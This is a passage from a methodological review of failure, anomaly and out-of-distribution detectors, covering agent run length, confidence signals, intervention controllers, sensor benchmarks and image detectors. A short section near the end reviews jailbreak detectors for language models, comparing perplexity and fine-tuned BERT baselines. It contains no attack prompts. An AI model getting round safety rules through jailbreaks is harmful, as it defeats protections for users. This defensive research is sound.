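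To test this, the researchers trained a 7B model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division. The average AUROC of trace length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with Dr. GRPO, so the division is not necessary for the rise. But both increases were small. Two of the ten datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, account for about 70% of the net rise with Dr. GRPO, and the AUROC fell on two others.

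Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, disputes that reasoning training makes output length a better uncertainty signal. The study includes two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a reasoning trace using the same weights, plus four other models. Althoubi had predicted in writing that length would work better for the reasoning models, but on MATH-500, a set of competition problems with open-ended answers, its mean AUROC was 0.872 for reasoning models and 0.878 for the others. The highest value was 0.929, for Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training.

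Althoubi explains the disagreement by answer format. Length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions, where responses vary less in length. Multiple choice also lowers the highest AUROC any signal can reach, because a lucky guess counts as correct. Althoubi calculates that no signal could have exceeded 0.735 for Gemma-3-12B on one four-option benchmark. The grading required an exact match, so it did not penalize long answers the way word-overlap labels do. Both studies' findings may hold for their own data, because training can strengthen the signal on short questions, while on open-ended mathematics the signal is strong with or without training.

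The studies also differ on what trace length measures. Devic and colleagues point to "forking tokens", words such as "maybe" and "wait" at which the model's next word is especially uncertain. Counting occurrences of the 50 most uncertain tokens gave an average AUROC of 0.738 on OpenThinker2, about the same as trace length. But longer texts contain more of almost every word. Althoubi counted hedging expressions in Qwen3-8B's output and got an AUROC of 0.807 on MATH-500, which fell to 0.474 after removing the part predictable from length. Hedge counts therefore added no predictive value beyond length in that test, although this does not prove that length is the underlying cause.

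A high AUROC did not lead to better decisions in Althoubi's study. Each model answered every problem eight times, and a plain vote selected the most common answer. Althoubi then gave more weight to answers with better confidence scores, using length and several other signals. None of the 280 combinations of method, dataset and model significantly improved on the plain vote, mainly because the weights changed the chosen answer in only 1.5% of cases. A vote compares answers to the same problem, so a signal that mostly separates hard problems from easy ones gives little help in choosing between them. *SELFDOUBT*, which proposes comparing expressions of doubt with explicit self-checks, reports that trace length also works inconsistently across models.

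### Failed coding runs and the step limit

The number of steps is the natural measure of an agent's effort. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed runs of three coding agents on two versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents try to fix real software bugs and tests check the result. Each thought, action and result counted as a separate step. Failed runs took more steps on average for every agent on both versions.

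| Agent and benchmark | Mean steps, successes | Mean steps, failures | Longest success | Longest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Lite | 61 | 80 | 297 | 296 |
| OpenHands, Verified | 54 | 99 | 295 | 297 |
| SWE-agent, Lite | 158 | 178 | 537 | 351 |
| SWE-agent, Verified | 152 | 180 | 447 | 377 |
| Prometheus, Lite | 87 | 136 | 192 | 691 |
| Prometheus, Verified | 147 | 221 | 546 | 715 |

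The longest OpenHands runs all ended between 295 and 297 steps, which suggests a limit of about 300. Such a limit produces part of the gap through unequal exposure, as in the robot tests, because agents that never find a fix keep working until they reach it. The limit also adds long failures, because a run that would have solved the bug at step 350 is counted as a failure at about 300 steps.

The limit probably explains only part of the gap. If 18% of the OpenHands failures on Verified ran to the limit and the rest were distributed like the successes, the average failure would take 99 steps, as observed. But by this rough calculation, the standard deviation would be about 101 steps, while the reported value is 81.

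SWE-agent's longest runs were successes, so its failures were not concentrated at a limit, and its relative gap was the smallest of the three. If its run lengths were normally distributed, a step count would have an AUROC of about 0.60 on Lite and 0.64 on Verified, based on the published means and standard deviations. These values are better than chance but far below those of the near-perfect timers in some robot tests.

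Bug difficulty may explain much of the remaining link between run length and failure, because hard bugs take more steps and agents fail on them more often. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites Mehtiyev and Assunção's analysis of 9,374 coding runs, in which the link reversed after they controlled for task difficulty. Extra steps may help on a given bug if the agent uses them to gather context and test its fix. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) warns that a predictor can get a high AUROC on pooled tasks by recognizing the hard ones, which is of little use for deciding when to interrupt a particular run.

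Averages from other collections have the same weakness. In *ReCast* (2026), failed agent runs averaged 25.9 steps and successful ones 17.2, but these figures pool different models and tasks. *DeployBench* (2026) calls run length a weak signal of success for agents that install research software, because the models with the longest runs were not the most successful. This comparison between models provides little evidence about whether one model's longer runs fail more often.

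Even a step count that predicted failure well might do so too late to prevent it. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examined 47 coding runs by continuing them many times from intermediate points. The median decisive step came 28% of the way through a run. A timer that waits until most successful runs have finished could save computing time on a failing run, but it would seldom go off before the decisive step.

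### Confidence halfway through a search

Uncertainty scores could be more useful than a timer if they gave earlier warning. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Last Step Matters* on hard questions, most of which require many web searches. They ran five open models on three benchmarks (15 combinations), with eight runs per question and at most 80 tool calls per run. The agents stated their confidence from 0 to 100 at each step, and four further scores came from token probabilities.

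Halfway through a run, no score had a mean AUROC above 0.60. At 90% of the run, all were still below 0.70. The AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.85 at the last step. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the current one improved the halfway result only to 0.62, and classifiers that combined five scores did no better than stated confidence alone.

Li, Yu and colleagues attribute the late rise to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of obscure questions, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of approach, with an average of 8.5 per run. An agent's confidence in a line of search is weak evidence about the final answer if the agent later abandons that line. Agents changed direction less often in command-line tasks, where earlier actions alter files and so constrain later ones. Halfway through those runs, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for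 the three models tested.

The prompt's wording may also have contributed. The main experiments used a prompt about how likely the next action was to find relevant information, and a search can be promising even when the plan is bad. Two other prompts, about the chance of a correct final answer, produced the same late rise, but the researchers tried them on only one model and two benchmarks.

The study has no step-count baseline, and one would be hard to add because progress is measured as a fraction of each run's final length. The halfway point is step 10 in a 20-step run and step 40 in an 80-step run, so doubling the step count there would give the final length, which is not yet known at that point in a run. A fair comparison would use all runs still active at a fixed step, such as step 20, as in the robot evaluations.

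The most encouraging early result comes from a second language model that monitored one agent's BrowseComp runs for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, its AUROC was 0.680, compared with 0.560 for the agent's stated confidence. If the monitor's score rises with the number of failed searches, some of this advantage may come from run length, because the first half of a long run has room for more of them than the first half of a short one.

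### TRACER's early warnings

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report much earlier detection in *TRACER*. Their agents handled customer-service requests for an airline, a shop and a phone company, with a language model playing the customer. At each step, TRACER takes the largest of four warning signs: improbable content words, repetition, a mismatch between a tool call and its result, and a mismatch between the agent's message and the customer's reply. The score for a whole run combines the highest step value with the average of the few highest values.

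Across three models and three domains, TRACER's AUROC ranged from 0.673 to 0.809 and was higher than that of four other uncertainty methods in all nine cases. But run length may also contribute to this score, as it does for robot monitors scored by their highest value.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score first crossed an alarm threshold in the first 20% of the run in 68.0% of failed airline tasks, 97.3% of failed retail tasks and 97.4% of failed telecom tasks. The figures for semantic entropy were 56.0%, 66.2% and 82.1%. But Tayebati and colleagues plotted only failed runs and gave no false-alarm rate. A timer that went off at the first step of every run would flag every failed run of at least five steps within its first 20%.

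The published AUROC puts a rough lower bound on the false alarm rate. Suppose an alarm goes off in a share *t* of the failures and a share *f* of the successes. If we pair every failure with every success, a share *t*(1 − *f*) of the pairs will have a flagged failure and an unflagged success. The score ranks all of these pairs correctly, so *t*(1 − *f*) cannot exceed the AUROC. On the retail tasks, *t* is at least 0.973 and the AUROC is 0.673, so *f* must be at least 0.31. If the alarm's balanced accuracy was also no higher than the AUROC, as is usual, *f* was at least 0.63. These bounds are approximate because the running alarm may rank runs differently from the score for the whole run, but they suggest that the alarm went off in a large share of successful retail runs.

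TRACER does not contradict the weak halfway results for search agents, because the tasks differ and a high detection rate without a false-alarm rate is not comparable with an AUROC. TRACER also does not include a step count among its baselines.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) included a step-count baseline on ALFWorld, a collection of household tasks in text form. The baseline treated each step as a separate case and ranked early steps as safer than late ones, which come mostly from long runs that fail. It had an AUROC of 0.817 and 0.755 in two sets of runs, while the confidence of an untrained 7B agent reached 0.793. Over the first three steps alone, the baseline's AUROC fell to 0.50. The untrained agents' confidence was also a weak predictor at the first step, with AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.60 across tasks, and 0.53 and 0.40 among runs of the same task.

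### A learned controller and a fixed schedule

A schedule can also replace a learned rule for when to intervene. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a controller called SURE-Act, which selects the kind of action a tool-using agent takes next: ask the user, look something up, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. The agent, a Qwen3 model with no further training, then writes the question or tool call.

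To train the controller, the researchers copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points. In each copy, they forced one permitted kind of action for one turn and then let the agent finish alone. They scored the 3,115 outcomes for success, cost and serious errors, and the controller learned to predict these results and rank the options.

When the controller stayed active for the whole run, it intervened at 93% of decision points and lowered the benchmark score by 0.071. Liu and colleagues therefore used a stopping rule that returns control to the agent for the rest of the run once the controller proposes the same kind of action three times in a row. With this rule, the controller intervened at 23% of decision points and raised the score by 0.034.

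The gain might come from well-chosen actions or just from a limited amount of intervention. To separate the two, the researchers ran a fixed schedule that intervened about as often as the controller (23.1% of decision points, compared with 22.6%) but always used the same kind of action, chosen in advance. Under the stopping rule, a controller that always makes the same proposal would intervene on the first two turns and then hand back control, whatever the user had said.

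| Comparison | Difference in score | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller and unaided agent | +0.0279 | 0.0076 to 0.0481 |
| Fixed schedule and unaided agent | +0.0082 | includes zero |
| Learned controller and fixed schedule, first run | +0.0197 | −0.0043 to 0.0437 |
| Learned controller and fixed schedule, second run | +0.0136 | −0.0143 to 0.0415 |

The first two rows alone cannot show that the controller beats the schedule. Liu and colleagues point out that this requires a direct comparison, and in both direct comparisons the interval for the difference includes zero. Pooling the two runs as if they were independent gives a difference of about 0.017, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.035. The real uncertainty is larger, because the test sets within a run reuse the same task families. A small benefit from the learned choices is plausible, but the experiment does not establish one.

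Results on unfamiliar tasks give some reason to attribute the system's gains to the schedule. On 89 task families the controller had never seen, it was no better than chance at identifying the best action, yet the full system still raised the 8B agent's score by 0.022. The controller's choices can hardly explain that gain, though the gain itself is uncertain, with an interval across task families from −0.021 to 0.066.

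At the stored decision points from the development tasks, always choosing the best action would have improved on the best fixed action by 0.111, whereas the controller improved on it by only 0.009. Part of the 0.111 is noise, because the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points when the researchers repeated the forced actions. No controller could therefore have predicted all of the original best actions.

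## Input statistics in anomaly, out-of-distribution and attack detection

Timers and length rules measure what a system did, but a rule can also use the input alone. On some benchmarks, such a rule can predict the answer without running any model. This problem has a long history in sensor data, where researchers have since replaced many of the affected benchmarks and metrics.

### One line of code on sensor data

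In time-series anomaly detection, a program receives a sequence of readings, for example from a server, a pump or a spacecraft, and must mark the abnormal stretches. By 2020, most papers reported results on a few public collections, including ones from Yahoo and NASA. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) asked whether learned detectors were needed for these collections. They called a problem trivial if it could be solved with a single line of code using basic operations such as differences, means and standard deviations.

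Wu and Keogh's line of code for the Yahoo collection flags a reading when the jump from the previous reading exceeds a limit. In the longer version, the limit is the average of nearby jumps, plus *c* times their standard deviation, plus a constant *b*. Some version of this line solved 316 of Yahoo's 367 series, or 86.1%. They consider this competitive with most published results and probably close to the best possible score, since some labels are wrong.

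Wu and Keogh used the labels to search for the best constants separately for each series, so the 86.1% describes the test set, like the length-only ceiling for robot rollouts, and doesn't measure the accuracy of a working detector. This matters less for the 193 series where *b* was the only constant needed. In those series, every anomalous reading jumps further than every normal one, so sorting the readings by jump size would put the anomalies at the top without any labels.

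In about half of the NASA cases, the readings change by many orders of magnitude during the anomaly. In others, a varying signal stops changing, which a check for three identical readings in a row would catch. Many anomalies in the Yahoo and NASA data also lie near the end of the recording. Many machines run until they break, so the recording stops soon after the fault. A rule that flags the last reading therefore has a good chance of being right without using the values. However, the last position, like the total length of a rollout, is unknown until the run ends.

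Wrong labels lower the scores of good detectors. In a widely used record of New York taxi demand, the labels mark five anomalies, including Christmas and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven more events that deserved a label just as much, such as Independence Day and a large protest. A detector that found only those seven would have scored zero.

### A metric that rewards random flags

For years, researchers scored these detectors with point adjustment, which counts a whole anomalous segment as detected if the detector flags any reading in it. They then computed F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged readings that are anomalous) with recall (the share of anomalous readings that the detector flagged).

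A detector that flags each reading at random with probability *q* has probability *R* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*m* of flagging at least one of the *m* readings in an anomalous segment, and one flag earns it credit for the whole segment. The same formula applies to random requests for help. In CoinRun, though, help at any one of several steps may actually have prevented the mistake, whereas here one flag is enough only because of the scoring method.

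If a share *γ* of all readings is anomalous, the adjusted flags correctly mark an average share *γR* of all readings and wrongly mark (1 − *γ*)*q*. Precision is therefore about *γR*/[*γR* + (1 − *γ*)*q*], and recall is *R*. The table shows the result for a detector that flags 1% of readings at random when 5% are anomalous.

| Segment length *m* | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
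| 10 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Without the adjustment, F1 would be 0.02 at every segment length. Kim and colleagues (2021) showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* that this also happens on real benchmarks. Under point adjustment, random scores beat the deep detectors in their comparison on every dataset except SMD, a collection of server records. They also found that an untrained network with random weights performed about as well as existing methods, even without the adjustment. Its output depends only on the input and the random weights, so it is close to a plain input statistic.

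*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) explains that the motive for point adjustment was that a human operator who gets one alert during an anomaly can inspect the readings around it and find the rest. This justifies the generous recall but not the inflated precision. One lucky hit in an anomalous segment of 500 readings counts as 500 correct flags, while a false alarm counts as only one wrong flag. Computing precision before the adjustment would keep it at 0.05 and lower the F1 from 0.91 to 0.10.

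Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter version, PA%K, which credits a segment only if the detector flags at least K% of it. With K at 20, the detector must flag 100 readings in a segment of 500, but one that flags 1% of readings at random would flag only five on average. Another variant counts only flags near the start of the anomaly.

### Newer benchmarks and metrics

Wu and Keogh released a replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, in which each test series contains exactly one anomaly. A detector outputs only the most likely location, so its score is the share of series it gets right. In one series, which records the force of a person's right foot during a walk, they replaced one step with a step from the weaker left foot. Nine out of ten volunteers found the change by eye. Wu and Keogh kept a few problems that one line of code can solve, because some real faults are that obvious.

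Scores on the archive still have plenty of room to improve. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) lists published methods with scores from 41.6 to 72.8 out of 100, while several older deep detectors scored between 19.0 and 27.6.

Liu and Paparrizos built a larger replacement, TSB-AD, from 1,070 series in 40 datasets (*The Elephant in the Room*). According to *Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), the official protocol uses 350 single-sensor and 180 multi-sensor series for evaluation and sets aside 68 others for tuning. Researchers who follow it cannot choose constants on the test series, which Wu and Keogh did for their one-liners. Point-adjusted F1 is still one of the benchmark's nine metrics, but the main one is VUS-PR. VUS-PR is based on the area under the precision-recall curve, computed with different amounts of tolerance at the edges of each anomaly.

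*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested whether random detectors can also do well on the newer metrics. Lyu ran 41 uninformative attempts on each of the 250 series in the UCR archive, including random noise, random walks and randomly placed spikes. An attempt succeeded if it scored at least 90% as high as the best of six real detectors. The table gives the share of series with at least one success.

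| Metric | 1 attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| AUROC | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| VUS-ROC | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| VUS-PR | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

With a single attempt, none of the replacement metrics has the flaw of point adjustment. Affiliation F1, which rewards flags near the anomaly, comes closest to having it. It gives an almost perfect score to a detector that misses the anomaly by four times the anomaly's length.

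In the columns for 10 and 41 attempts, Lyu picks the best attempt separately for each series. A researcher who runs a detector with several random seeds and reports the best one normally picks a single seed for the whole benchmark. Good luck on some series then cancels bad luck on others, so the gain is much smaller than in these columns.

The formula for repeated chances also helps to explain why the metrics differ. If a random attempt had the same 11% chance of success on every series under affiliation F1, the best of 41 attempts would succeed on 1 − 0.89^41, or 99%, of them. The actual figure is 98%, so luck seems to be enough on almost any series. Under VUS-PR, a uniform 2% chance would give 56%, but the actual figure is only 8%, so the successes must keep coming from the same few series. Lyu found that the real detectors also scored close to zero on those series, which makes 90% of their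 score easy to reach.

A random score can reach a high AUROC by chance here because a single anomalous segment behaves almost like a single case. The score may happen to rise or fall in that segment, so its AUROC varies widely around 0.5. Precision-based measures vary less, because anomalies make up only 0.34% of the readings in the median UCR series and random flags are almost always wrong. These measures are less effective at ruling out lucky scores when anomalies are common. On Numenta's collection, where the median share is 10%, the best of 41 random attempts succeeded on 25% of series even with VUS-PR.

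*Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) corrects scores for chance. The adjusted score is (*V* − *E*)/(*M* − *E*), where *V* is the measured score, *E* is the average score of a random detector and *M* is the score of a perfect one. On the UCR archive, a random detector typically gets a VUS-ROC of about 0.60, so a detector that scores 0.80 is only about halfway from random to perfect.

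Evaluations still need to test simple input statistics after correcting for random scores. *Normality Constraint Learning* (2026) compared large pretrained time-series models with two one-line baselines, squared differences between readings and the variance in a moving window, on 361 series from ten datasets. The pretrained models often failed to beat these baselines without an added method for learning what normal readings look like. The paper's own method improved the models considerably, but the baselines still did better on some series, especially those with very simple repeating patterns.

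### Compressed file size as an OOD score

OOD detectors that flag images when a generative model assigns them a low probability have a similar weakness. A model trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigns higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to its training photographs.

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez et al., 2019) traced this to image complexity, measured by file size after lossless compression. A plain white square compresses to almost nothing, while random noise barely compresses. For models trained on CIFAR10, the correlation between compressed size and log-probability was between −0.90 and −0.96. In a controlled test, the researchers made images of random noise simpler by averaging over larger and larger blocks, and the model's probability for them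 rose steadily.

They corrected the score by subtracting the compressed size from the number of bits the model would need to encode the image. A high result means the trained model compresses the image poorly compared with a general-purpose compressor. The table gives AUROCs against CIFAR10 training images. The middle column treats smaller files as more suspicious, the reverse of the direction Serrà and colleagues reported.

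| Unfamiliar images | Low probability (Glow model) | Small compressed size | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.001 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.083 | 0.923 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR100 (other small photographs) | 0.582 | 0.517 | 0.736 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.621 | 0.586 | 0.863 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.644 | 0.931 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

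File size alone is enough to detect the handwritten digits and nearly enough to detect the house numbers, so a high AUROC on those two sets is little evidence that a detector recognizes unfamiliar content. However, an operator has to choose whether to flag small or large files, and cannot do so without knowing what kind of unfamiliar image to expect. Random noise has the largest files. Flagging both unusually small and unusually large files could catch digits and noise, but it would probably do little for CIFAR100, whose files are about the same size as CIFAR10's.

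On faces, the corrected score is far better than probability or size alone, so the trained model contributes useful information even after complexity is accounted for. The improvement on CIFAR100 is less convincing. The corrected scores were compared with those of the exact training images, so even new CIFAR10 photographs, which the model should treat as familiar, had an AUROC of 0.618. Part of the CIFAR100 AUROC of 0.736 may therefore mean only that the model had not seen those particular images. With PixelCNN++, another generative model, the CIFAR100 AUROC fell to 0.535. With the Glow model, the AUROC for house numbers ranged from 0.787 to 0.974 depending on the compressor.

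The underlying bias also appears in image generators newer than the 2019 models. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) found it in rectified-flow models and cites earlier work that found it in diffusion models.

### File formats and image width

Wu and Keogh illustrated their argument with an imaginary set of mosquito photographs in which one species came as JPEG files and the other as GIF files. A program could then classify every picture correctly by file format alone. Several datasets for detecting AI-generated images have had this kind of flaw.

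*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a collection in which all the real images share one JPEG compression table and all the synthetic images share another, so the file header alone is enough to tell them apart. One detector had an AUROC of 0.9961 on this collection, but the researchers cannot tell how much of that came from traces of image generation and how much from compression.

In GenImage, a common benchmark for the same task, the real images come from JPEG files and the fakes from PNG files. This can distort tests of robustness as well as accuracy. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that one detector seemed to improve when the images were heavily compressed. The real images had already lost detail to JPEG compression, so further compression initially changed them less than the fakes. When the researchers first saved all images in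 the same format, the gain halved from 0.022 to 0.011, and almost all of the remaining gain came from images made by a single generator.

A detector does not necessarily use a shortcut that is present in the data. *Déjà VAE* (2026) reports that image width alone solves Chameleon, a benchmark of AI-generated images from the internet. To measure how much learned detectors benefited from this shortcut, the researchers gave each fake the dimensions of a randomly chosen real image. This removed the shortcut but also meant resizing and recompressing every fake, so they measured the effect of that processing separately. The processing lowered the detectors' scores by 5 to 11 points, and the loss of the shortcut lowered them by only 0 to 4. The detectors' scores were therefore mostly not due to width, although a width rule would have beaten them on the original benchmark. The detectors resize or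 crop every image to a fixed square, which removes most of the information about width.

### Softmax confidence against eight rivals

Softmax confidence is another simple baseline that is hard to beat, but it depends on a trained classifier. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared it with eight other confidence scores, including ensembles, MC Dropout and a separate network that learns to predict the classifier's confidence in the true answer. The paper tested how well each score identified the images that the classifier got wrong, using six datasets that included tissue samples, CT slices, chest X-rays and retinal photographs. The test images were of the same general kind as the training images.

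None of the eight other confidence scores consistently beat softmax confidence. Bernhardt and colleagues used the same network design and dropout training for all the scores wherever possible, so that a better classifier would not look like a better confidence score. They got the same result with two other network designs, though they left out three of the more computationally demanding methods. Ensembles classified images more accurately than single models (68.2% compared with 66.3% on kidney cells, for example), but they were not consistently better at ranking their remaining errors below their correct classifications.

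Softmax confidence is often too high, but it can still work as a warning. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated one model whose confidence equals its true chance *p* of being right and another whose confidence is 0.9 + 0.1*p*. The second model's confidence is 95% when its true chance is only 50%. Both models rank the cases in the same order, so both have an AUROC of 0.82, and only the alarm threshold has to change.

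Several of the rival methods had done well at detecting OOD inputs or at matching stated confidence to accuracy, but those strengths did not carry over to finding errors on familiar kinds of images. Similarly, the unfamiliarity that Deep SVDD measured in CoinRun was a poor guide to when help was needed. Softmax confidence was also the best method overall in the comparison by Jaeger and colleagues, which included unfamiliar inputs.

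These results are a reason to doubt that the competing methods justify their extra training or computing time. But Bernhardt and colleagues did not test a rule based on an input statistic, such as image brightness or file size, so we can't tell from their comparison how much of the task such a rule would solve. The AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, but at a false-alarm rate of 20%, the scores still missed a large share of the errors on most datasets.

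### Detectors of attacks on language models

There is less evidence on trivial rules for attack detection. Jailbreak detectors try to separate ordinary prompts from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model ignore its safety rules. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) includes perplexity as a baseline. On nine families of hand-written jailbreaks, perplexity's AUROC ranged from 0.0035 to 0.97, while that of the paper's own detector, FJD, ranged from 0.85 to nearly 1.00. Perplexity was the best of five methods on one family and did worse than chance on two.

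An AUROC of 0.0035 means that perplexity separated the attacks from ordinary prompts almost perfectly but ranked them in the wrong order. As with file size and house numbers, the statistic is informative, but no single direction works for all cases, and an average over the families would hide this. Perplexity also requires a trained language model, so a detector that beats it may still do no better than a length rule or a list of keywords.

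*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) gives a reason to test keywords. Its best detector was a version of BERT, a small language model, fine-tuned on jailbreaks and ordinary prompts. Certain words also distinguished the two groups. When the researchers withheld one type of jailbreak from training and tested on it, they concluded that performance would probably drop for types unlike those in the training data. Both findings would make sense if BERT had partly learned the vocabulary of particular attacks. A keyword count on the same prompts, including the withheld types, would show how much of BERT's performance a simple rule could match.

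## Alarms judged by what happens after the intervention

Even an accurate alarm can do harm, because an operator has to respond to it, for example by stopping the run, resetting the robot or telling the agent to reconsider. The alarm may come too late to save the run, or it may interrupt a run that would have succeeded. To measure both effects, researchers run the same tasks with and without the intervention. In some of these experiments a timer did about as well as a learned system, and in others the best policy was not to intervene.

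### Rescued runs and spoiled runs

Suppose an agent succeeds on a share *b* of its tasks without intervention. Intervening rescues a share *ρ* of the runs that would have failed and spoils a share *β* of the runs that would have succeeded. The success rate then changes by *ρ*(1 − *b*) − *βb*, which is positive only if *ρ*/*β* is greater than *b*/(1 − *b*). An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has four successes for every failure, so *ρ* must be more than four times *β*. A more accurate alarm improves both rates, but they also depend on how the agent reacts to the interruption.

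Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, found that this reaction can matter more than the accuracy of the alarm. They trained a small language model, the critic, to predict from an agent's steps whether the run would fail. On unseen tasks the critic had an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure was above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning to the agent's context. The system could intervene up to three times per run.

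The table gives success rates in percent. The ranges cover both kinds of intervention, each with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence. HotPotQA questions require facts from several documents, and ALFWorld is the collection of text-based household tasks.

| Agent and benchmark | Unaided | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B, HotPotQA | 57.0 | 49.7 to 54.7 |
| GLM-4.7, HotPotQA | 70.3 | 66.7 to 70.3 |
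| MiniMax-M2.1, HotPotQA | 64.0 | 34.7 to 38.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B, ALFWorld | 5.8 | 6.9 to 8.6 |
| GLM-4.7, ALFWorld | 14.7 | 13.4 to 15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1, ALFWorld | 16.1 | 15.3 to 16.6 |

On HotPotQA, no variant beat the unaided agent, and MiniMax-M2.1 lost more than 25 points. Vasudev and colleagues traced all the spoiled runs to interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. One agent correctly gave "Gweilo" as a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, but after three interventions it answered in Chinese characters instead of the English spelling and failed the question. MiniMax-M2.1 often got stuck retrying, and the share of its runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

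The same researchers compared the critic with trivial rules, using Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA and undoing the last action each time.

| When the system intervenes | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0 |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48.3 |
| At a random 50% of steps | 41.7 |
| As often as the critic, without reading the run | 49.0 |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0 |
| Critic, threshold 0.6 | 51.0 |
| Critic, threshold 0.7 | 54.0 |

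The rule that waited until after step 5 came within a point of the critic's best result, and both did worse than leaving the agent alone. Differences of a few points mean little here, because the test had only 100 questions and the critic with a threshold of 0.6 averaged 54.7% in the main experiment. On ALFWorld, undoing actions only after step 5 also did worse than leaving the agent alone, with 4.3% success compared with 5.8%, while the critic raised success to between 6.9% and 7.9%.

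Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating the two rates in a pilot of about 50 tasks before turning on any intervention. In their ALFWorld pilot, Qwen-3-8B failed 89.3% of the time, and the intervention rescued about 12% of failures and spoiled about 56% of successes. The expected change is 0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56, or about +4.7 points. In the full test on 202 tasks, the best variant gained 2.8 points (*p* = 0.014), so the pilot estimate had the right sign. However, the 56% is a very rough estimate because the pilot had so few successes.

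Their pooled counts for HotPotQA and GAIA, a set of tasks for general AI assistants, are harder to accept. The counts for MiniMax-M2.1 are 61 rescued and 62 spoiled runs, which would almost cancel out, but its success rate fell by at least 25 points on both benchmarks. The measured success rates are therefore more trustworthy than the estimates of the two rates for each model.

Better prediction alone could not have raised the success rate much on HotPotQA. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would increase it by 4.0 to 7.7 points, depending on the agent. Running each task twice and keeping the better attempt would add 6.7 to 11.0 points, because it never disturbs a run in progress.

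### A second try as the placebo

A rescued run might have succeeded on a second try without any help. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens using π0.5, a vision-language-action model, with its weights fixed. They tested it on four simulated tasks: hitting a block with a hammer, rotating a QR code, and placing one object to the left or to the right of another. The model samples its movements at random, so three unaided runs from the same starting scene differed in outcome in 39% to 60% of scenes, depending on the task.

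Sheng and colleagues' pipeline has a monitor and a corrector. The monitor raises an alarm when the arm has almost stopped moving late in a run. The corrector, a small neural network that reads only the arm's joint angles, then steers the arm for 40 steps before π0.5 takes over again. The corrector was trained on rescues computed by a planner with full access to the simulator. They ran each of 324 scenes per task three times with the pipeline and three times without it, which makes 3,888 pairs. As a placebo, they also ran the unaided policy again from the same scene.

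| Task | Unaided success | Change with the pipeline, in points (95% interval) | Failures rescued by the pipeline | Failures rescued by a re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 54.0% | +13.5 (9.4 to 17.7) | 63.5% | 43.2% |
| QR code | 60.8% | +0.6 (−2.9 to 4.2) | 40.7% | 43.3% |
| Place left | 38.3% | +2.3 (−1.0 to 5.6) | 22.5% | 20.8% |
| Place right | 34.0% | −0.8 (−4.3 to 2.5) | 21.5% | 21.5% |

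On the hammer task, the pipeline rescued 63.5% of failures and spoiled 29.1% of successes. With a failure rate of 46% and a success rate of 54%, the net gain is 0.635 × 0.46 − 0.291 × 0.54 = 0.135, or 13.5 points. The placebo rescued 43.2% and spoiled 36.8%, for a net gain of 0.432 × 0.46 − 0.368 × 0.54 = 0. A re-run has no net effect because it is another draw from the same policy. The placebo therefore doesn't reduce the 13.5 points, but it shows that about two thirds of the apparent rescues required no intervention. Reporting only the rescue rate would have made the pipeline look about three times as effective as it was.

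Sheng and colleagues then replaced the monitor with a timer and the corrector with a scripted retreat, which moved the arm back towards its position 120 steps earlier. On the hammer task, the timer went off at step 148, which is 1.2 times the step by which three quarters of successful training runs had finished. The timer with the retreat gained 15.3 points on that task, and the original monitor with the retreat gained 14.9.

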